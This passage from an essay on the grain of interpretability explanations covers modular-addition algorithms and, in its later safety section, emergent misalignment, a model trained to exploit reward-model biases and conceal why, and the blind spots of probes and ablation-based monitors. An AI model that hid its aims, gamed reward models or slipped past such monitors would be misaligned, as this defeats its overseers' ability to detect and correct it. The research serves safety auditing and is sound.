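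But Woodward's reply to her, which was to separate factors that can vary independently, doesn't solve the new problem, because the variables that a flexible map produces can already vary independently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that we can intervene on one of them without changing the others.

The resulting explanations are also bad for different reasons. "Sophie was in circumstances in which she would peck" is true but tells us almost nothing. "The network adds y and z first" is informative, but we could support "the network adds x and y first" equally well.

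The two problems also differ in whether experiments can detect them. Franklin-Hall's variable lists every circumstance in which Sophie would peck, so no new circumstance can refute it, whereas a map trained on a limited set of inputs can fail on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained their maps for the indirect-object task on one set of names and tested them on another, IIA was low, apparently because the maps had memorised facts about particular names.

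### Many explanations of one small network

Allowing only simple maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

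In one search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 complete interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

In the other search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to the algorithms' variables. They found 159 such mappings with an IIA of 1, and both algorithms fitted the network.

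They repeated both searches on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may contain two copies of a variable. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the small amount of added noise, so few cases could expose a wrong explanation. The number of explanations fell as they increased the number of logic gates a network was trained to compute from one to four, which suggests that richer behaviour constrains explanations more.

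However, using a larger network doesn't seem to solve the problem alone. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which had three neurons each, they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

Proportionality can eliminate explanations that differ from a better one only by including needless detail, but it can't choose between two algorithms when neither one's variables determine the other's. For example, we can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". If we know whether "A or B" and "A and B" are true, we can't always tell whether "A without B" is true. If we know whether "A without B" and "B without A" are true, we can't always tell whether "A or B" is true. Neither algorithm is a coarser version of the other, so we need other evidence to decide which one the network uses.

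Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. We could accept more than one explanation if each helps us predict and control the network. We could also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. They doubt that simplicity is enough, because it seems wrong to reject a completely different explanation just for having one more node.

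### What makes an abstraction explanatory

Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard respond to Sutter and colleagues in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm under a complicated map, but say that not every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour.

If we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one time, they think causal abstraction under some map would be about as much as we could ask for. The map lets us control the network's output by setting the algorithm's variables, which is all an interventionist requires. But researchers usually see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Often they can't define the task precisely.

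Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If she checks each pair separately, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the variable we labelled "same" covered only a narrow range of cases. To pass this kind of test, a network has to assign new inputs to the right values of the variable by itself. It is unlikely to do so if the variable exists only under a map that has little to do with how the network works.

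Geiger, Harding and Icard think linear maps are partly justified because later layers can easily read information in linear form. They knew of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation, though researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks. They also cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help to predict how models handle variations on a task. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and changing the currency shouldn't affect the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and task.

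This is a good reply to the problem of arbitrary maps, and the test with new names shows how to apply it. But it doesn't determine the grain, because "Add all three numbers", the algorithm with S, and the full network all predict the sums of new numbers equally well. To choose between them, we need to know whether we also want to predict what happens when someone changes part of the computation, and which part.

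Geiger, Harding and Icard have a reason to avoid the finest description, because they think good explanations are compact as well as predictive. They imagine a network that follows the pair-checking algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in would have a higher IIA, but the simpler one may explain more, partly because it lets us call the exception a mistake. We might call it that if the larger system tends to correct it. The simpler algorithm is slightly less accurate, so researchers who choose it should report its IIA and list the inputs on which it fails.

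## Whether different models share an algorithm

If an algorithm fits one network, it may fit others too, which can look like a reason to prefer it to any list of neurons or features. The argument runs as follows:

1. Networks with different weights perform a task by the same algorithm.
2. The differences between these networks make no difference to the behaviour.
3. The algorithm is therefore the proportional level at which to explain the behaviour.

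The second premise is demanding because conditional irrelevance requires *every* network that carries out the algorithm to behave in the same way, including networks that nobody has trained. Two networks that share an algorithm and give the same answers show only that the algorithm is multiply realisable.

Even if the algorithm guarantees the behaviour, the premises don't rule out a more general description that also guarantees it, and the conclusion requires that there isn't one. If there is, the algorithm is enough for the behaviour but not required, just as a scarlet target is enough to make Sophie the pigeon peck, though any red target would do.

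Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on modular addition, where numbers return to zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

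The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. We can follow the steps for 10 + 3 modulo 12, where each hour is 30°:

1. Represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. This gives (0.5, −0.87) for 10, at 300°, and (0, 1) for 3, at 90°.
2. Combine them with two trigonometric identities:
 cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
 sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
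3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the new point. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is 1 o'clock, so 1 gets the highest score.

The right answer, 1 o'clock, scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A second circle, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, helps because the right answer again scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. When we add the scores from both circles, the right answer has a total of 2, and the next-highest total is 1, for 3 and 11.

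The trained network used five circles, each with its own step size, or frequency. Scores of this form explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the algorithm describes the network, but it comes from interventions on that network, not from comparing it with others.

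### Another way to get the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and described a rival algorithm, the pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The angle of 1 o'clock is twice that, so the network only has to double it.

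The clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs together, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues mixed normal attention with fixed, uniform attention in varying proportions. As the share of normal attention grew, the networks switched sharply from mostly pizzas to mostly clocks. Some networks in between may combine the two algorithms.

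If w is the angle of one step, the algorithms give a possible answer c these scores on each circle:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c));
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint of the two numbers. Both 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 equal 1 modulo 12, but the right answer gets a score of 0.26 for the first sum and 0.97 for the second. When the two numbers are directly opposite each other, as in 9 + 3 and 10 + 4, their midpoint is the centre and the score is zero, so a single circle can't separate the answers 12 and 2. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite have scores close to zero, and the network needs other circles to compensate.

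Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy, so whether a network is a clock or a pizza makes no difference to which answer it gives, as the second premise requires. But it does affect how strongly the network favours the right answer, so the premise fails if that is what we want to explain. With one circle and a modulus of 12, the clock's score for the right answer is 1 for every pair, while the pizza's is above 0.9 for only a quarter of them.

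The difference also affects how the networks respond to damage. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles in the representation of the numbers, the clock network still got every sum right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% right, and its errors depended on the difference between the two numbers.

Not all of these networks use circles. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles at the input. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

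### One algorithm for clocks and pizzas

We could rescue the first premise by describing the algorithm more abstractly. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, do this with an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us split a sum modulo 12 into a sum modulo 3 and a sum modulo 4. For 10 + 3, the remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders modulo 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 modulo 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so 10 + 3 equals 1 modulo 12.

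A prime modulus such as 59 doesn't split this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron is active for numbers that lie close together when the numbers are arranged around a circle with a certain step size. Different step sizes group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common. This description fits both the clock and pizza algorithms.

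McCracken and colleagues trained many transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers, and fitted the input to each first-layer neuron with two waves, one for each number. They could usually replace the neurons with the fitted waves without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks favoured frequencies that correspond to exact groups.

They also predicted how many frequencies a network needs. In an idealised model, m random frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm over every other answer, with probability at least ρ, if

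m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. The highest possible score is m. With n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the highest score. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and so did the number of frequencies in the trained networks.

Whether this abstract algorithm is proportional, or merely more general than the clock and the pizza, depends on the effect:

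| What we want to explain | Does it differ between clocks and pizzas? | Best description of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer an accurate network gives | No | The sum of the inputs |
| How strongly it favours the right answer | Yes | Clock or pizza |
| Which sums it gets wrong with one circle left | Yes | Clock or pizza, with the frequency |
| How the number of frequencies grows with the modulus | No | The abstract algorithm |

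In the first row, the abstract algorithm is too specific, because a lookup table would give the same answers without any circles. In the next two rows, it is too general, because it groups together networks that behave differently. The last row is the only one where it includes what matters and nothing more.

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstraction to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph. Programmers can implement this method with different data structures. The comparison suggests the same limit, because breadth-first search explains the order in which a program visits the graph's nodes, but we have to know the data structure to explain how much memory the program uses.

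### Are clocks and pizzas really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the textbook clock doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one described as a clock and the other as a pizza, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a disc, as averaging predicts, rather than the circle a clock would produce. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance.

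A trigonometric identity explains the disc. A typical first-layer neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a fixed angle for that neuron. This equals

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

which contains the pizza's dependence on a − b. If the neuron has a different, unrelated angle for each input, the identity doesn't apply. The group then retains the two numbers' positions separately, and its states form a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs in the transformers and tori in networks that kept the two inputs apart before the first layer of neurons. A disc is a linear projection of a torus, so they conclude that all these networks use the same family of shapes.

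This is good evidence for the first premise, because two supposed rivals have nearly the same internal geometry across hundreds of training runs. It is weaker evidence for the second, because networks whose first-layer neurons receive similar inputs can still use those inputs differently in later steps and produce different outputs. Zhong and colleagues found that their two main networks differed in how much the score for the right answer depended on a − b. On a measure where 0 means that only a − b matters, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

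Projection can also remove information. On a torus, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 are at different points, but on the disc both are at the centre. The description "the network uses a torus or a projection of one" therefore fits all these networks but doesn't identify which of them will perform poorly on opposite numbers.

### Agreement on the wrong algorithm

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a shared algorithm over a wider range of tasks. In the main task, a network has to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. They proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. The clock algorithm is a special case, because matrices can also represent rotations.

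Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where similar training always produces the same features and circuits, from weak universality, where networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They trained two kinds of network on seven tasks, with four random starting points each, and reported that the same algorithm fitted every network. But the networks learned different sets of matrices, and even different numbers of sets, so the results supported only weak universality. They concluded that interpreting a single network isn't enough to understand the others.

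Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, then repeated the experiment on reorderings and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons respond to simple facts about a reordering, such as which object comes first. For example, one neuron receives a number from each input, and the two numbers cancel if and only if the combined reordering puts object 5 first. The network identifies the answer by combining many such facts.

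If Stander and colleagues are right, the agreement that Chughtai and colleagues found was less impressive than it seemed. Researchers who apply the same analysis to many similar networks can make the same mistake about all of them. Many successful fits show that the networks have something in common, but it may not be the proposed algorithm.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors inside the network, which links the matrices to the groupings that Stander and colleagues found.

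They also devised a test that a vague unifying description would fail. They turned each explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. There are 120 ways to order five objects, so running the network on all 14,400 pairs of orderings gives its exact accuracy. A good explanation should provide a guarantee with less computation. The program based on their explanation ran three times faster than checking every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

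To do well on this test, a description must include enough detail to support a guarantee but leave out enough to save computation. For the networks without a 95% guarantee, we can't tell from this result alone whether the explanation is wrong or the calculation is too conservative. Because the test concerns accuracy over all pairs, it can show that an explanation has the right grain for explaining that accuracy, but not for explaining a single answer.

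### Arithmetic in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three medium-sized language models trained on general text also use the clock algorithm, which suggests that the algorithm is not limited to small networks that only add. The models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a position that increases with the number and angles that repeat at regular intervals, as a number's last digit repeats every ten. The paper notes that the models could have added without the repeating angles, and conjectures that the clock makes them more accurate.

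*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a related finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism, based on tens, both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. A small network trained only on months would probably learn circles suited to a modulus of 12. Llama seems instead to have adapted its general addition mechanism, presumably by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and converting 14 to February.

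"Both networks add on circles" would be true but would omit this conversion. If Llama answered "April" instead, we would need to know whether the mistake arose in the addition or the conversion. The shared description would not help, because only one of the networks performs a conversion.

A model could also add by combining many partial rules, with no single procedure that covers every sum. For 36 + 59, one rule might favour answers between 90 and 99 and another might favour answers that end in 5. Together, the two rules select 95. This can be compatible with the clock, because a neuron that reads a circle with a period of ten could act as the rule about the last digit. We could test which description is better by suppressing one such neuron. If the model then gets only some sums wrong, we need to cite the individual rule to explain the errors, even if the clock describes how the whole set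 of neurons normally works.

### Comparing models without writing down the algorithm

So far, researchers have had to describe an algorithm before they could ask whether two models share it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to answer the question without this step. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test uses this idea:

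1. Make variants of each model by changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. These variants should still use the same algorithm.
2. Check whether a model's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of vectors are close if a linear map can turn each into the other.
3. Repeat this in both directions and calculate

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

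where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is how often the model's own variant is at least as close.

If the models are indistinguishable, their own variants should win half the comparisons. In 100 rounds, that means 100 wins out of 200 and a score of 1. With 160 wins the score is 0.4, and with 200 it is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, then made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

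Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. Within Pythia, models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters seemed to share an interpretation, so they suggest that researchers could study the smaller model to understand the larger one.

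For this task, the first premise seems to hold within each family but not between them. A more general algorithm that covers both families, such as "output the name that isn't repeated", may be a description of what the models achieve and not of how they do it.

Researchers using this method must know which parts of a model don't matter before they can make variants, and different ways of finding circuits often disagree about which parts those are. The test could also miss a shared algorithm if one model's vectors aren't a linear transformation of the other's. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared ordinary next-word prediction in GPT-2 with naming parts of speech, the average score was 0.48, slightly higher than the average among the four sorting algorithms.

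The method also can't determine the grain. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that equivalence has absurd consequences without one. Whether we expect a model that sorts upwards to match one that sorts downwards depends on whether we treat the two as the same algorithm. The score can measure how similar the models are, but we still have to decide which differences matter to the effect.

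### One answer or many networks

A shared algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining one network's answer at the level of the algorithm. If a network answers "1" to 10 + 3, what that answer depended on is determined by how that network responds to interventions. The same holds for Sophie the pigeon. Red would still be the proportional cause of her peck if every other pigeon in the laboratory pecked at triangles of any colour. If the others all pecked at red but Sophie pecked only at scarlet, red would be too general to be the proportional cause of her peck.

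The argument from universality goes wrong here because its second premise is about differences between networks. To explain one network's answer, we need to know which differences in that network's state would have changed the answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Another network may add just as well with five other frequencies, but frequency 14 is still relevant to a network that relies on it.

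Universality can still provide some indirect evidence. If hundreds of similar networks add numbers by representing them on circles, a sensible first hypothesis is that the next one does too, and we may need fewer experiments to confirm it. The hypothesis is less certain for a network with a different architecture or training. In either case, experiments on the network itself are better evidence.

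We might instead ask why trained networks in general succeed at modular addition. A good explanation should then leave out whatever varies between successful training runs. The particular frequencies vary with the random starting point, and the networks succeed anyway, so "the network combines enough different frequencies" is a better explanation than a list of five frequencies.

For this question, mathematics can also support the second premise. McCracken and colleagues' inequality applies to random sets of frequencies, including sets that no network has learned, and shows that most sufficiently large sets will work. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) analyses three idealised networks, built from cosine waves, square waves or both, and proves that all three almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. With enough neurons, then, the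 shape of the wave doesn't matter to accuracy either. These results hold only for idealised models, but they come much closer to establishing conditional irrelevance than does finding the same algorithm in a few trained networks.

A shared algorithm explains how the networks succeed but not why training produces it. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers a possible reason. It argues that a network's representations must form a closed helix if they vary continuously and the network learns that neither the order nor the grouping of the numbers affects their sum. The task would then explain why networks with different weights arrive at similar solutions.

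Results from other kinds of network fit this suggestion. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime, where discrete logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Saying that both tasks involve addition on a circle helps explain how networks learn arithmetic in general, but to explain why this transformer answered "5", we also have to say how it converts numbers into exponents.

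Nanda and colleagues' network shows that a network can produce the same answers in different ways. Early in training it gave the right answers to pairs it had memorised, and later it gave the same answers by adding angles. The algorithm that trained networks end up with explains only the later answers, even though the architecture, inputs and answers are the same in both cases.

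## The grain that safety claims need

A network can often produce the same output in more than one way, and safety claims differ in how many of these ways they cover. The claim that a certain feature made a model recommend a crime covers one way of producing that output, while the claim that the model will never recommend a crime covers every way it could do so.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the explanation has to cover |
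|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | This feature made the model recommend a crime | One cause and what would have happened without it |
| Monitoring claim | This monitor will notice requests with harmful intent | The ways such requests are likely to arise |
| Absence claim | The model has no mechanism for deceiving its users | Every way the model could deceive them |
| Guarantee | The model errs on at most 4% of all permitted inputs | Every input, with a limit on the effect of anything left out |

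Interventionists require only that at least one intervention on a cause changes the effect, so one good experiment on one feature can establish a causal claim. Absence claims and guarantees, however, have to cover every route to the behaviour.

They don't always need the finest description, though. Suppose that every fine state y of a network belongs to a coarse state π(y), and that the true risk f(y) never differs from the coarse prediction g(π(y)) by more than ε. Then

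max f(y) ≤ max g(π(y)) + ε,

and we only have to check the coarse states. When ε is zero, this is Woodward's conditional irrelevance. But the limit has to hold for every state. An average error of 0.001 over 1,000 states is compatible with an error of 1 in a single state, which may be the dangerous one. Exhaustivity therefore matters more here than detail. A list of 10,000 neurons that omits one route to the behaviour is very detailed, but it can't support an absence claim.

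### Persona features

Some models become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by further training OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or bad advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

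They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle of the model:

1. They compared each feature's average activation before and after the further training, on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers.
2. They kept 1,000 features whose activation had increased and steered the original model with each.
3. They selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

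The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The subtraction result is better evidence about the retrained models because it shows what they would have done with less of the feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

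Whether a single feature is the right grain depends on the effect we want to explain. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. The retrained models also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any one model's full pattern of misbehavior. The toxic persona is therefore a reasonable cause to cite for broad misalignment, but we need several features to explain which harms a model tends towards.

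Since ten features could each produce misalignment, suppressing one of them doesn't show that a model has no other route to it.

### The hidden objective

The right cause can also be more general than any of the features researchers find. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers trained to have a hidden aim. They taught it that reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, have 52 biases. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even in an omelette. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal why it did so.

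The model also exploited biases it had never practised exploiting. This is better explained by a general aim of doing whatever it believes reward models favour than by 47 separate habits, because the biases have nothing in common except that the model believes reward models favour them. That aim is proportional to the whole pattern. A proportional explanation of why the model put chocolate in an omelette also has to include its belief about chocolate, since the aim would not have produced chocolate without that belief.

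Four teams, who didn't know how the model had been trained, then tried to find the cause of its odd behaviour. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. On the best team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes by browsing SAE features, but an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same query later worked just as well.

The features did better than search when the researchers started from the omelette recipe. A search for similar text found only recipes, while the features active during the recipe included some about reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate, a causal claim that search alone couldn't support. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the four teams compared.

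A later experiment shows how a dictionary can have the wrong grain for an audit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit a similar model using an SAE trained only on generic text. The agents found features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The SAE didn't reliably help them find the root cause.

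### What a monitor has to track

A monitor can detect a behaviour from a reliable symptom rather than a cause, and we don't always need to explain why it works. If it catches all of 300 randomly chosen examples of the behaviour, we can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of similar examples, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound doesn't apply to examples of a different kind. For those, a causal explanation can help by showing whether the monitor tracks something the behaviour depends on or something that merely accompanied it in the test.

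Linear probes are the simplest monitors of a model's internals. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2025 that SAE features did worse than such probes at detecting harmful intent.

One possible reason is that the category is broader than any one feature. Suppose harmful intent activates one of four narrow features, each on a quarter of harmful prompts. A monitor that uses one feature catches 25% of harmful prompts. A probe trained on the label "harmful" can weight all four directions and catch nearly all harmful prompts. It can also use information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The result fits the *MIB* benchmark, where directions trained for a known variable did better than selected SAE features.

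This doesn't make the probe's direction a better causal explanation, because the probe learns to predict a label and the model may not use that direction. But if an operator would respond to all harmful requests in the same way, a monitor doesn't need to distinguish between them to guide that response.

Features can be more useful when nobody has labelled examples of the problem yet. Wang and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

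The researchers knew which behaviour to look for when they selected this feature. To see whether the method could work without that knowledge, they ranked features by how much their activation had increased on the training data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. An auditor might well have noticed them from their descriptions, but the researchers still needed examples of misalignment to test which features caused it.

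### Ruling out a mechanism

Suppose a model misbehaves if either of two internal signals is on, and the second is off on all 1,000 test prompts. Ablating the first signal stops every observed case. That signal did cause those cases, but it would be wrong to infer that the ablated model can no longer misbehave, because it still will whenever the second signal is on.

The second signal may exist even if a feature dictionary has no entry for it, since it may lie in the reconstruction error. An algorithm that fits the tests perfectly doesn't rule the signal out, because other algorithms may fit equally well. Researchers can search for the worst case instead of measuring the average, for example by having an adversary choose which pieces of a decomposed model to remove. This makes the test stricter, but it covers only the interventions the search can make.

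The choice of layer matters too. In the repeated audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found mentions of reward-model bias when they translated activations from just before the model's midpoint into text. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, they found mentions of specific biases but not of the general idea. Someone who looked only at that later layer might have concluded that the model had many odd habits and no common aim.

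A failed search is still some evidence of absence if we know how often the same search succeeds on models that do contain the mechanism. Suppose we initially give a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that our method finds such aims 75% of the time and never reports one falsely. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%.

The 75% matches the three out of four teams that succeeded, but four teams are far too few to establish a rate. An aim that researchers planted through a small, identifiable part of the training data may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Audits of deliberately altered models are valuable mainly because they let us estimate these success rates, which we can't do for a model whose aims nobody knows.

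A claim that something is absent from a model also needs a definition of that thing. Williams and colleagues list questions that researchers need to answer before they can detect deception from a model's internals, including what counts as deception and whether current models have the mental states it requires. A search for false statements, for example, will miss cases where a model misleads people with true ones.

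### Compact proofs

To guarantee how a network behaves, we have to prove something about every possible input. The most direct proof runs the network on all of them, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to run. An explanation can shorten the proof by letting us treat many inputs together. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as "compact proofs of model performance". A coarser explanation gives a shorter proof but a weaker bound.

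We can see the trade-off in an invented network that takes two digits as input. Each digit makes a contribution, and the network answers correctly when the two contributions add up to more than zero. The first digit contributes 3 for eight of its values and 1 for the other two. The second contributes 1 for eight of its values and −2 for the other two. The sum is negative only when the contributions are 1 and −2, which happens for 4 of the 100 inputs.

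| What the proof uses | Quantities to calculate | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only a run on every input | 100 | 96% |
| The contribution of each value of each number | 20 | 96% |
| The first number's contributions and a minimum for the second | 11 | 80% |
| A minimum for each number | 2 | 0% |

The second proof is shorter than the first but just as strong, because the contributions add up and the combinations it skips contain no further information. The third relies on a coarser explanation, in which the first number mostly determines whether the network is right. We know only, perhaps from the size of the weights, that the second number contributes at least −2, so we can guarantee a correct answer only when the first number contributes 3. The last proof gives a minimum sum of −1, so it can't guarantee any correct answers.

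The network's real accuracy is 96% throughout. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that our explanation omits something important, even if the network works well.

What an explanation omits matters more in deep networks. Suppose that our description of each layer is wrong by at most 0.01, and that each layer can double any error it receives. After ten layers the total error could be as large as

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23.

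In practice many of these errors may cancel, which is why an approximate circuit can predict a model's behavior well on average. But a proof can't rely on the errors canceling unless the explanation shows why they do.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to interpretability by criteria from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity and how well an explanation extends to new cases. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account.

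The evidence so far comes from small networks, such as those that combine reorderings of five objects, and the method gave strong guarantees for fewer than half of those. For guarantees about the behaviour of large language models, someone would also first have to define a term such as "harmful answer" precisely enough to use in a proof.

### The grain of a text description

A natural language autoencoder translates activations into English. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation vector, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models reconstructed between 60% and 80% of the variance.

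Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a way to define the grain of such a description. If μ(c) is the share of activations of which a statement c is true, the statement's informativeness is

I(c) = −log μ(c).

A statement that is true of every activation, such as "the model is processing text", carries 0 bits of information, and one that is true of 1 in 1,024 activations carries 10 bits. Statements are also ordered by entailment. "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" entails "the model plans to end the line with an animal", just as "scarlet" entails "red".

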